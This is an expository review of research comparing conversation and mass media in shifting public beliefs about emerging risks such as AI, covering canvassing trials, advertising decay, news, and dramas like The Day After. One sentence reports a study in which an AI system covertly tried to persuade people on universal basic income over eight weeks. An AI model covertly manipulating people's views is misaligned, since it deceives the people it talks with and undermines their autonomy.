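# Conversation and mass media in changing public views of emerging risks, including AI

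## The two channels and how lasting change is measured

Most people learn of a new danger from mass media or conversation rather than direct experience. Researchers in political science, psychology and communication have compared these two channels since the 1940s, mostly in elections and later for prejudice, health and climate change. The same comparison now arises for AI risk, meaning serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to loss of human control and extinction. The question is whether conversation changes beliefs about such a risk more than mass media does, and whether the change lasts longer.

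### Broadcast and conversation

A broadcast campaign sends one message to many people at once, by television, radio, press or online video, with no reply from the audience. Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, describe the classic form as a few powerful institutions using a small number of channels to reach a large audience that has no control over what those institutions produce. According to Macmillan's *Defining Mass and Mediated Communication*, a textbook chapter, the sources are usually professionals such as publishers, reporters and advertisers, who have trouble knowing their audience without feedback. Experiments often reduce the broadcast to a static message, a fixed text or video that cannot respond to the recipient.

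Interpersonal communication runs in both directions but reaches far fewer people than mass media. A canvasser who holds ten-minute conversations can have at most six an hour, and fewer when some doors go unanswered. The listener can object, ask what a word means, or say that the whole thing sounds like a film, and the speaker can answer that point and skip whatever the listener already accepts. The speaker may be a friend whose judgement the listener has known for years or a stranger on the doorstep, whereas a broadcast has a professional with an evident purpose.

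These differences usually occur together. If a ten-minute conversation outperforms a thirty-second advertisement in a trial, the cause may be the replies, the tailoring, the human contact, or the twentyfold difference in length. Newer media separate these features. Boukes and colleagues observe that chatbots and algorithms that tailor content to single users move broadcasting towards conversation. A chatbot can answer objections from millions of people at once without a human taking part in the exchanges.

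### What makes a risk "emerging"

The International Risk Governance Council's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) define emerging risks as new risks, or familiar ones that become apparent in unfamiliar conditions. Little is known about the possible losses or their probability, and parties with different interests may dispute what is known. ISO's specification *Risk management* (2023) likewise lists newness, insufficient data and a lack of verifiable information. Both documents are written for organisations that must manage a risk. Studying persuasion also requires considering the audience, so the working definition here has three parts: few people have personal experience of the danger, experts' estimates of it diverge, and most people's opinions about it are weak.

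When people have no experience of a risk, nobody can counter a warning by saying they have lived beside the danger for years without harm. But the warning is also abstract, and IRGC notes that people find it hard to imagine what has never happened. This could be a particular problem for conversation. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks with a stranger for about ten minutes, listens without judging, and the two exchange personal stories. The method depends on those stories, and hardly anyone has one about losing control of an AI system.

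Disagreement among experts has a similar double effect. Listeners who have not settled on an estimate of the risk may defer to whoever explains the matter patiently, but sceptics can pick an expert who agrees with them. Conversation probably has some advantage here, because the listener can ask why the experts disagree, whereas a thirty-second advertisement has to leave the dispute out.

Weak opinions should be easy to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides some evidence from a survey at a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or comparable catastrophe). The people who knew least about the subject beforehand raised their estimates of the risk most (the correlation between familiarity and change was −0.38). But opinions that change easily may also change back. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*,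 found that advertising in American races for governor and Congress had larger immediate effects than presidential advertising, and that these effects faded sooner.

One proposed explanation for why some changes of opinion last longer than others is that people form opinions in two ways. People who care little about a subject answer from whatever they happen to remember, so their new opinion lasts only as long as they remember the message. People who weigh a message as they receive it keep their judgement even after they forget the message. If that is right, a conversation's effect should outlast an advertisement's to the extent that the conversation makes people weigh the message.

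AI may not fit the third part of the definition for much longer, because views of its risks differ by party, and opinions that line up with party are on their way to becoming firm. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

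### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds. Pollsters measure it by asking which issues matter most. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest when Gallup asked before the 2026 midterm elections. Factual knowledge is measured with questions that have a right answer, such as which gas contributes most to global warming. Beliefs about the size of a new risk have no agreed right answer, and they can concern the risk to society or to oneself. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This worry is about a personal risk, and a much narrower harm than extinction. Support for policy is a view about what governments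 should do.

A single poll question often blends several attitudes. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). One respondent may have been thinking of extinction and another of a relative's job, and we can't tell from the answer whether either would change their vote over it. The survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used separate seven-point scales for whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation.

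Separating these outcomes matters because one can change without the next changing. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, links awareness to exposure to information, but finds that support for legal regulation depended largely on whether respondents thought existing policy was adequate. Someone can come away from a campaign more alarmed and still believe that current law is adequate. A trial that finds a shift in salience therefore does not contradict one that finds no shift in policy support.

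### Why talkers and non-talkers cannot simply be compared

If a survey finds that people who discuss AI risk with friends worry about it more than people who do not, the conversations may have caused the worry. But worried people also start conversations, and a job in software or a habit of reading the news could produce both. Wording the survey questions more carefully does not remove this problem.

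Without a comparison group, measuring the same audience before and after an event cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having just been in a room where one answer was plainly welcome. At the Harvard talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. That is a large increase, but the audience had chosen to attend and its median was already 50% before the talk.

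Random assignment deals with the first difficulty. If a lottery decides who gets the conversation, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, and researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. In door-to-door canvassing, though, most people assigned to the conversation never have it, because they are out or do not answer. Nickerson (2005), in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments*, warns against counting them with the comparison group, because people whom canvassers can reach differ from those they cannot, often in ways that affect the outcome.

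Analyzing people in their randomly assigned groups avoids that bias but dilutes the measured effect, because the treatment group includes people the canvassers never reached. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) gives an example in which a conversation moves people by 5 percentage points and canvassers reach 20% of their list. The difference between the whole groups is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 point, and detecting it reliably takes about 80,000 completed surveys. If canvassers could reach everybody, 3,200 would be enough. The variance of the estimate is about 4σ²/(NA²), where σ² is the variance of the outcome, N is the number of people in the trial and A is the share reached, so reaching a fifth of the people instead of all of them requires 25 times as many surveys.

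The remedy is a placebo conversation, in which canvassers visit the comparison group in the same way but talk about something unrelated, such as recycling in a trial by Broockman and colleagues. The researchers then compare only the people who came to the door in each group. The variance falls to 4σ²/(NA), so in the example above canvassers would try to reach 16,000 people and the researchers would survey the 3,200 they reached. Nickerson lists three assumptions: the same sort of person takes part under both scripts, the placebo does not itself affect the outcome, and the same sort of person drops out afterwards. The first assumption is fairly safe if the scripts diverge only after the person at the door has given a name.

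A polite person may tell a canvasser what the canvasser hopes to hear. Researchers therefore recruit people beforehand to a series of surveys on various subjects, without mentioning canvassing, and measure the outcome in a later survey that appears unrelated to the visit. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, used this design to study deep canvassing, with a placebo of about one minute and follow-up surveys from four days to several months later. The survey taken before the visit also helps researchers detect when results have shifted because some people stopped responding. Broockman and colleagues give the example of phone calls in favour of Hillary Clinton that annoy Donald Trump's supporters into refusing the follow-up. The remaining respondents would look more favourable to Clinton even though nobody had changed their mind.

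Broadcasts are harder to test in this way because a station cannot send a programme to only half its audience. Researchers can randomise whole stations or regions, but this leaves them with few units to compare. They can also show people a static message in an online survey and ask for their opinions minutes later. This is cheap, but researchers cannot learn how long any change in opinion lasts unless they question the same people again.

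### Measuring the size of an effect

The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcome between people assigned to a treatment and people assigned to a comparison group, whether or not they took part. Dividing it by the share of the treatment group who took part gives the effect among those participants, provided that assignment did not affect people who did not take part and that nobody in the comparison group received the treatment. The standardised effect, d, is a difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which lets researchers compare results from different scales.

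In an example with invented numbers, a lottery assigns 1,000 people to a conversation about a new risk and 1,000 to a comparison group. In the first group, 40% have the conversation. Later, all 2,000 people rate the risk from 0 to 100. The first group averages 52 and the comparison group 50, with a standard deviation of 25.

- Intent-to-treat effect: 52 − 50 = 2 points
- Effect among those reached: 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 points
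- d: 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 for everyone assigned, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20 for those reached

Dividing by the share of people reached enlarges both the estimated effect and its uncertainty. In Nickerson, volunteers telephoned Boston voters before the 2001 mayoral election and reached 55.4% of the people they tried. Turnout was 56.1% in the group assigned to calls and 54.5% in the comparison group, a difference of 1.6 points. The estimated effect among those reached was therefore 1.6 ÷ 0.554, or 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.8 points, nearly as large as the estimate.

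Values of d around 0.1 are common in this field and are less negligible than they sound. In one trial by Kalla and Broockman, an average d of 0.09 accompanied a rise from 29% to 33% in the share of immigration policies that people strongly supported. Comparing intent-to-treat effects across channels also requires some caution, because a canvassing trial with a placebo design averages over people who came to the door, while a trial of television advertising averages over everyone in the area, including people who never turned on the television.

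### Measuring how fast an effect fades

Decay is the shrinking of an effect after contact ends. The simplest description is exponential, in which the effect loses the same fraction of what remains in each period:

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here E₀ is the effect at the start, t the time since then, and h the half-life, the time in which the effect halves. Over six weeks, or 42 days, an effect with a half-life of three days halves fourteen times, which leaves 1/16,384 of it. An effect with a half-life of three months, taken as 90 days, has not yet halved.

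| Time since contact | Share left, half-life 3 days | Share left, half-life 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50% | 98% |
| 1 week | 20% | 95% |
| 2 weeks | 4% | 90% |
| 6 weeks | 0.006% | 72% |

In the invented example, the 5-point effect among people reached would shrink to 0.0003 points after six weeks in the first case and to 3.6 points in the second. An effect that starts half as large but fades at the slower rate becomes the larger of the two after just over three days.

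Real effects seldom follow the formula exactly. When Hill and colleagues fitted several curves to the same data on presidential advertising, the exponential gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power function, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, gave 2 days. The power function fitted slightly better because most of the effect disappeared within days and a small remainder persisted for weeks. A half-life is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which curve was used, and a trial with a single follow-up cannot show which curve applies.

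How long a change in views lasts may depend as much on what the message changed as on the channel that carried it. Across the 18 experiments in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, about half of the average effect remained after ten days. The hypothesis behind them was that effects would fade quickly when a message only brought a consideration to mind, and last longer when it gave people new information. If so, a gain in salience should fade before a gain in knowledge, whether it came from mass media or conversation.

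## Advertising campaigns and how fast their effects fade

Most of the field evidence on how long a broadcast campaign's effects last comes from election advertising. Political campaigns spend heavily on it, pollsters survey voters almost daily while it runs, and candidates occasionally let researchers randomize where and when the advertisements appear.

### The Texas experiment

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, ran an experiment using about $2 million of television and radio advertising from Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. The advertising ran for three weeks in January across 20 media markets, areas whose homes receive the same local stations. In 18 of these markets, the researchers randomly chose when the television advertising began and how much of it ran, so they could compare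 markets still waiting for advertisements with markets that already had them. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day, and there was a short follow-up survey a month after the television campaign ended.

The main television advertisement appealed largely to state pride, showing landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry talked about being proud to be a Texan. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, the heaviest volume of television advertising improved Perry's relative standing among voters by 6 percentage points. The average gain was 4.73 points in the weeks when advertisements aired. A week later it was −0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and nothing remained by the March primary. The radio advertisements listed more of the governor's specific accomplishments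 but had no significant effect. J-PAL estimates that the television advertising cost less than $5 per voter shifted, though those voters had shifted back within a week or two.

Gerber and colleagues think priming explains this pattern better than lasting changes of judgement. On this account, the advertisement brings a pleasant image of the governor to voters' minds, and that image shapes their answers to pollsters while it is fresh. The experiment had only 18 randomised markets, and its weekly analysis cannot show whether the effect lasted one day or six. Perry was also a sitting governor whom Texans already knew, and the advertisement told them little that was new. An advertisement about an emerging risk would give people more new information, so its effect might fade more slowly.

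### Why part of the effect survives

Hill and colleagues measured the decline day by day. They combined records of television advertising in the 75 largest American media markets with interviews of roughly 12,000 people during the last two months of the 2000 presidential race. Because a new sample was interviewed each day, they could link each person's preference to the advertisements that ran locally on the day of the interview and on each of the 42 days before it.

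Their model adds up past advertising and gives older advertisements less weight:

A = Σ w(t) × [log(Rₜ + 1) − log(Dₜ + 1)]

Here Rₜ and Dₜ are the number of Republican and Democratic advertisements that an average household would have seen t days before the interview. The logarithms make each extra viewing on a given day count for less than the one before. The weight w(t) shrinks as t grows, and the researchers looked for the rate that best predicted people's preferences. If the weight follows a power function proportional to (t + 1)^−d, with their estimate of d = 0.62, then 51% of an advertisement's effect remains after two days, 28% after a week and 10% after six weeks. Hill and colleagues put the half-life in the 2000 race at about four days. A later check on the 2012 race gave about three days.

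In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives, the half-life was only one to two days, and hardly any effect lasted beyond five. If one candidate's advertisements reach each household twice a day and the opponent's reach it once, the model gives the heavier advertiser 0.5 points from a single day's advertising in a presidential race and 2.5 points in a smaller one. Six weeks of such advertising are worth 2.9 points by election day in the presidential race, compared with about 21 points (42 × 0.5) if the effects didn't decay. In the smaller race, they are worth 2.6 points, barely more than the effect of a single day.

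These figures are observational, and campaigns advertise in the same places where they knock on doors, so canvassing could explain some of the apparent effect. Hill and colleagues adjusted for this. As a check, they also looked at the roughly 7% of people interviewed in 2000 who said they never watched television news, and found that presidential advertising had no detectable effect on them. County election results showed the same steep decline. One viewing of an advertisement on the day before the election affected votes about 28 times as much as one viewing during the preceding six weeks, so people do vote on preferences that would have faded within days.

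Hill and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of race to the two ways of forming opinions. In their account, more people care about a presidential race, so more of them weigh its advertisements as they watch. Differences by education in the presidential data fit this account. Advertising had a sizable but brief effect on the least educated voters, a smaller but longer-lasting effect on those with a middling level of education, and almost no effect on the most educated. The explanation is still tentative. Few of the smaller races had much early advertising, so the data could have missed a small lasting effect.

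AI risk probably resembles the House race more than the presidential one, at least for people who have given it little thought. A campaign might change their views a lot, but most of that change could fade within a week. A candidate can deal with this by advertising just before the vote. In the 2010 race for governor of California, Meg Whitman spent $140 million, mostly on summer advertising, while Jerry Brown spent $25 million. Whitman led until mid-September, when Brown began to spend, and then lost soundly. A campaign to inform the public about a risk has no election day to aim for, so if its effects faded this fast, it would have to keep running. Hill and colleagues note that a continuous flow of messages can sustain a short-lived effect.

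### Learning a fact without changing an opinion

Advertisements about issues are closer to risk communication than advertisements for candidates are. In *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021), Kalla and Broockman ran the first field experiment on whether interest groups' television advertisements change opinions on issues. They randomly assigned 31,404 individual voters to three weeks of advertisements about either immigration or protecting transgender people from discrimination, two issues on which researchers have also tested deep canvassing. They also randomised whether voters received an apparently unrelated survey while the advertisements were still running, one day after they stopped, or three days after.

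Voters recalled the advertisements, so the campaign had reached them. They also remembered a fact from one of the advertisements. But three of the four had minimal influence on opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day.

A campaign can therefore teach people something without persuading them, and a pollster who tested only recall would still count it as a success. A new fact changes an opinion only if the person thinks it is relevant and does not already have a reason to discount it. For example, a viewer might remember for months that prominent researchers have warned of human extinction from AI but be no more worried than before, perhaps because the viewer assumes that somebody is dealing with it.

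The effects of some one-way messages last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, gave people one of five opinion articles to read. The articles moved views on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the shift lasted at least a month. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an earlier experiment with news stories for and against regulating hog farms. People who read the story in favour were 24.1 percentage points more supportive of regulation than those who read the story against, and three weeks later the gap was 25.2 points.

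Hog farming is a useful comparison for an emerging risk because few readers can have had firm views on its regulation, and they probably heard little more about it in the following three weeks. The articles also had room for an argument, which a thirty-second advertisement does not, and the readers, unlike a television audience, had a reason to finish because they were taking part in a study. The rapid decay in Texas may therefore reflect brief messages and inattentive viewers more than the lack of conversation. If so, finding that a conversation's effects last longer than an advertisement's would not show that they last longer than a good article's.

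### Whether repeated messages add up

A single advertisement has very little effect. The Climate Advocacy Lab summarises 59 experiments that tested real advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 respondents. The advertisements slightly changed how favourably people saw the candidates and had no significant effect on vote choice. Defenders of mass media can reply that people watch the same channel for years, so many tiny effects might add up.

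Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamic Persuasion* with three experiments that surveyed the same people more than once. In November 2017 they surveyed about 7,400 Americans on marijuana policy, with further surveys one and two weeks later. In each of the first two surveys, participants read a short article from Fox News, a conservative cable channel, opposing legalisation; one from MSNBC, a liberal cable channel, supporting it; or one about grocery shopping. Some participants were randomly assigned an article, while others chose which one to read.

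To measure persistence, the researchers followed people who were randomly assigned their first article and chose their own in the second week. The Fox article immediately moved opinion 0.13 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect was about the same size a week later and 0.21 standard deviations after two weeks, though this apparent growth is well within the margin of error. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect at any point.

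In July 2021 the researchers ran two simpler experiments on whether the government should break up large technology companies. Participants saw articles or a video clip once, then answered the same questions again about a week later. The table gives the change in how many of nine companies people wanted to break up, compared with people who saw material about food or shopping.

| Message | Change at once | Change about a week later |
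|---|---|---|
| Fox News articles | −0.21 | near zero |
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News video | −0.31 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |

After a week, the videos retained between a third and a half of their effects, while one set of articles kept its effect and the other lost it. These estimates are rough, because only 38% of participants in the article experiment and 54% in the video experiment returned for the second survey, but they suggest slower decay than Kalla and Broockman found for television advertisements, again among people a study had asked to pay attention.

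The experiments could not establish how much repetition adds. In the marijuana study, 1,192 people were randomly assigned articles in both weeks, but they were split among nine combinations of articles, with no more than 148 people in each. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about −5 times to almost 6 times the effect of one. Baum and colleagues calculated that, even if a second Fox article worked as well as the first, a decisive experiment would need 12,146 participants in the simplest design and 36,439 in the full nine-combination design. If the second article added less, which they think is likely, it would need even more. The objection that single messages understate the influence of media is therefore unresolved, and addressing it requires a different kind of experiment.

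### Whole campaigns online

One alternative is to vary a person's entire exposure to political advertising for weeks. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

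Removing the ads for six weeks made no detectable difference to political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates, so any small effects of seeing them had not built up to a measurable size. The samples were large enough to rule out an effect above 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.024 on how favourably people saw Donald Trump.

But only 26% of the presidential advertisement showings in the Facebook comparison group tried to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and most went to the party's own supporters. Participants could also see political advertisements elsewhere, and the race was in its final weeks after months of national attention. Allcott and colleagues caution that advertising may do more when opinions are less settled, so the null result is weaker evidence about a campaign on AI risk than its precision might suggest.

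In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) added exposure instead of removing it. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators from August to December 2024. The most effective encouragement was a quiz every two weeks, with $20 for correct answers about the creators' non-political content. Participants offered this incentive watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed non-political creators, partly because that comparison group became more conservative.

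The difference in policy views was clearest just before the November election and weaker in January. The January survey doesn't cleanly measure how fast the effects faded, because participants kept watching the creators after the payments stopped. Political knowledge had risen at both surveys, even among people who followed non-political creators. Creators who seldom mentioned politics changed policy views about as much as those who discussed it constantly, with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more informative and trustworthy. An AI safety organisation might therefore gain more from a few videos by a cookery or gaming creator whom people already like than from regularly publishing its own.

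Months of contact do not necessarily produce a larger effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI system covertly tried to change people's views on universal basic income. It shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks.

Climate change is the closest of these subjects to AI risk, since many people know about both dangers mainly from what others tell them. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports a field experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, who showed online video ads for a month to conservative voters in one congressional district in Missouri and one in Georgia. The videos used spokespeople whom conservatives were likely to trust. A total of 1,600 surveys before and after the campaign showed that Republicans' understanding that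 global warming is happening and is mostly caused by humans rose by several percentage points. The gain was about as large as Perry's in Texas, but comparing opinion before and after the month does not show whether it lasted any longer.

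## News coverage, drama and the case of The Day After

The best case for mass media rests on news coverage and drama rather than thirty-second advertisements, which are a poor test of what mass media can do. Newspapers and television channels can return to a subject for months, and a drama can hold an audience for two hours while it shows what living through a disaster would be like.

### Agenda-setting

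Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. Coverage changes these priorities more readily than it changes people's opinions about the issues. If a newspaper runs a front-page story on water shortages every day for a month, readers will probably rank water higher among the country's problems, but they may still disagree as much as before about whether to build reservoirs or raise prices.

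In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, Fiske (1986) explains the difference by where opinions come from. On this account, people get their policy views from the groups they belong to, lifelong values and traumatic historical events, and the people around them reinforce those views. People can think about an issue more often without giving up their groups, values or views.

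Coverage might have more effect on opinions about an emerging risk, because those opinions are weak. But Fiske also notes that when an issue becomes more salient, people's existing reactions tend to become more extreme. Heavy coverage of AI risk could make worried people more worried and dismissive people more dismissive without changing average concern in the polls much.

Agenda-setting is hard to demonstrate because editors choose subjects that already interest their readers, so coverage and public interest would rise together even if coverage had no effect. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news organisations to publish at randomly chosen times. Recruiting and coordinating 48 mostly small American outlets took nearly five years, and 33 of them took part in the main experiments.

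In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose which week the articles would run. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, so a story about one town's water supply would show an effect only if people posted more about water in general. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

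On the first day after publication, posts in the policy area rose by 19.4%. The effect then shrank to about zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, a 10.4% increase relative to the whole week's volume. King and colleagues report a 62.7% increase because they compare the week's extra posts with one average day's volume. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from regular posters posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

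The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles. King and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean anybody changed their mind, since people who already agreed may have spoken up. They also ran their experiments in weeks when they expected little other news, which probably helped the articles get noticed. Still, about three small outlets got thousands of people to discuss a policy area, which suggests that some of the influence of news coverage may come from the conversations it starts.

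### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) replaced much of people's viewing for a month. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN, which was more critical of then-president Donald Trump. The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and most were strongly conservative (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*).

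About 40% of them, chosen by lottery, were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evening instead. They watched an average of 5.8 hours a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020. To get paid, they had to answer questions about the programmes, and on average got 12.4 out of 15 right, the researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* gives some of the differences from the comparison group:

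| Belief or opinion | Effect of watching CNN |
|---|---|
| Other countries controlled the pandemic better than the US | +6 points |
| Joe Biden would end police funding | −6 points |
| Support for voting by mail | +7 points |

The CNN viewers also rated the issues that Fox emphasised as much less important, as agenda-setting would predict. Their ratings of Trump fell by 3 points, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted. General attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed about the same. Although the viewers started out distrusting CNN, they learned particular facts and changed which issues they considered important, which is more than most of the television advertisements in Kalla and Broockman's earlier trial achieved.

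Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and, by Lempinen's account, to their former opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, though many effects seemed to have disappeared. Forgetting is one possible reason, but Fox also gave its returning viewers a competing account of the same events night after night, and Broockman and Kalla argue that such steady coverage replenishes partisan beliefs.

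How long a month of coverage affects people may therefore depend on what they watch next, and the effect could last longer when nobody is broadcasting the opposite message. Some emerging risks may meet no opposing message in their early years, but this is less true of AI as Democrats and Republicans in the United States increasingly disagree about it.

The experiment also lasted only a month, whereas people follow the news for decades. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) encouraged people in Türkiye to follow online news from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of it, and the researchers report some ideological moderation.

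### Radio drama in Tanzania

The longest-lasting effects in this group of experiments come from fiction. Green, Groves and colleagues (2023), in *A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage*, tested a two-hour drama in rural Tanzania about a charismatic girl facing forced marriage. The writers drew on Islamic teachings about a woman's right to consent, which were already familiar to many listeners, and avoided appeals to human rights or Tanzanian law. The researchers invited a random sample of 1,200 villagers to a presentation, and 83% came. Some villages heard the drama and others a placebo programme.

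Two weeks later, villagers who had been offered the drama were 9 percentage points less likely to support forced marriage and 5 points less likely to support early marriage. The researchers also asked about perceived norms, or what people think others in their community accept. These matter because people who have privately changed their minds may say nothing if they expect their neighbours to disagree. Listeners were 6 points less likely to think others supported forced marriage and 8 points more likely to think others would report a case to local officials. The evidence for changes in perceived norms was weaker than for changes in attitudes.

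Fifteen months later, the researchers interviewed 97% of the villagers again. The effects had shrunk, but listeners' attitudes to early and forced marriage still differed from those of the comparison group. No advertising trial has shown anything close to this. However, the drama did little at first to change political priorities, such as support for a hypothetical candidate who campaigned against early marriage.

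An environmental drama tested in the same region had a different pattern of effects. Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues (2024), in *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection*, played villagers a one-hour story about a ranger who runs for office to stop a corrupt official from selling off the mangroves. The characters also talk about climate change. The trial covered 1,360 people in 34 villages, and the comparison villages heard a drama about gender-based violence.

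For many of these villagers, climate change was close to an emerging risk. They had seen their surroundings deteriorate, but in the comparison group 44% had never heard of climate change and another 28% had heard the phrase but couldn't explain it. After four weeks, the people who had heard the drama knew more about climate change. They also ranked the environment higher among their village's priorities and were 7.6 percentage points more likely to put environmental protection ahead of big development projects. But they were no more willing to attend workshops on the subject, and the drama did not change what they believed others in the community thought about cutting firewood without a permit.

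After 18 months, the gain in knowledge remained, but the effects on attitudes and priorities, though still positive, were too small to distinguish from zero. Rahmani and colleagues interpret this as agenda-setting. In their view, the drama made people think more about the environment, but without further messages other concerns displaced it. The result also fits the expectation that new information lasts longer than a temporary increase in salience. The attitudes to forced marriage are the exception, perhaps because the whole of that drama argued for one judgement about a practice that listeners knew from their own lives. A drama about losing control of AI could draw on much less that its audience knew from experience.

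These trials may overstate what a broadcast would do. The environmental drama played to a seated audience at an event with free refreshments, whereas people at home can switch the radio off. The researchers also assigned whole villages to one drama or the other, so neighbours could talk about the story for months afterwards, and the measured effect includes any effect of those conversations. A trial that sent the same recording to isolated individuals might find a smaller effect.

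Drama can also change what people do without changing the attitude that seems to underlie it. Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020), in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure*, showed video dramas in randomly chosen Ugandan villages. Measuring only attitudes would have missed the dramas' effects. Several months later, villagers condoned violence against women as much as before, but they were substantially more willing to report it, and fewer women experienced it.

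### The Day After

The best-studied broadcast about a catastrophic risk is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that the American network ABC showed on 20 November 1983. It follows farmers, students and a doctor in and around Kansas City before and after a Soviet attack. Most of them die at once or fall ill from radiation, and the survivors get little help from the government. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million, the largest ever for a television film. Adams, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, put it at more than 80 million.

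Weeks of argument surrounded the broadcast. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement to stop building up nuclear arsenals, saw the film as free advertising. They organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides, and members of one physicians' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the day of the broadcast. Supporters of nuclear deterrence complained that the film would frighten people into backing policies that harmed American interests. Many viewers therefore encountered the film together with news coverage and conversations about it.

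Three groups of researchers tried to measure the film's effect, using methods that captured different parts of it. Adams and colleagues telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. The interviews were so close together that other events are unlikely to explain a difference. But people interviewed before the film had already seen the publicity, and those interviewed afterwards had had little chance to discuss it, so the comparison isolates the film's immediate effect. Adams and colleagues did not find that the film transformed views on defence or nuclear war. The one surprise was that support for President Ronald Reagan rose, as it often does for a leader in a crisis.

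Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards, so their results reflect much of the controversy and conversation as well as the film. They found substantial changes, but many appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have missed most of that influence, because the publicity had reached both groups.

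Feldman and Sigelman also questioned a panel of people before and after the film. Fiske reports that they found people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it with others. The film made people more pessimistic about the aftermath, including food, medical care and their own survival, but did not change their policy preferences. Less educated viewers showed the largest increases in thought and worry. Worried people may have talked more, so the link with discussion does not show how much the conversations added.

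Fiske's review of dozens of studies of the film and Schofield and Pavelchak's survey agree on some outcomes and conflict on others:

| Outcome | Fiske | Schofield and Pavelchak |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks | Rose |
| Expected chance of surviving a war | Fell | Fell |
| Estimated likelihood of a war | No change | Changed |
| Belief that one's own actions could help prevent war | No change | Fell |
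| Intention to act | Rose, mostly to seek information | Rose, especially among viewers |

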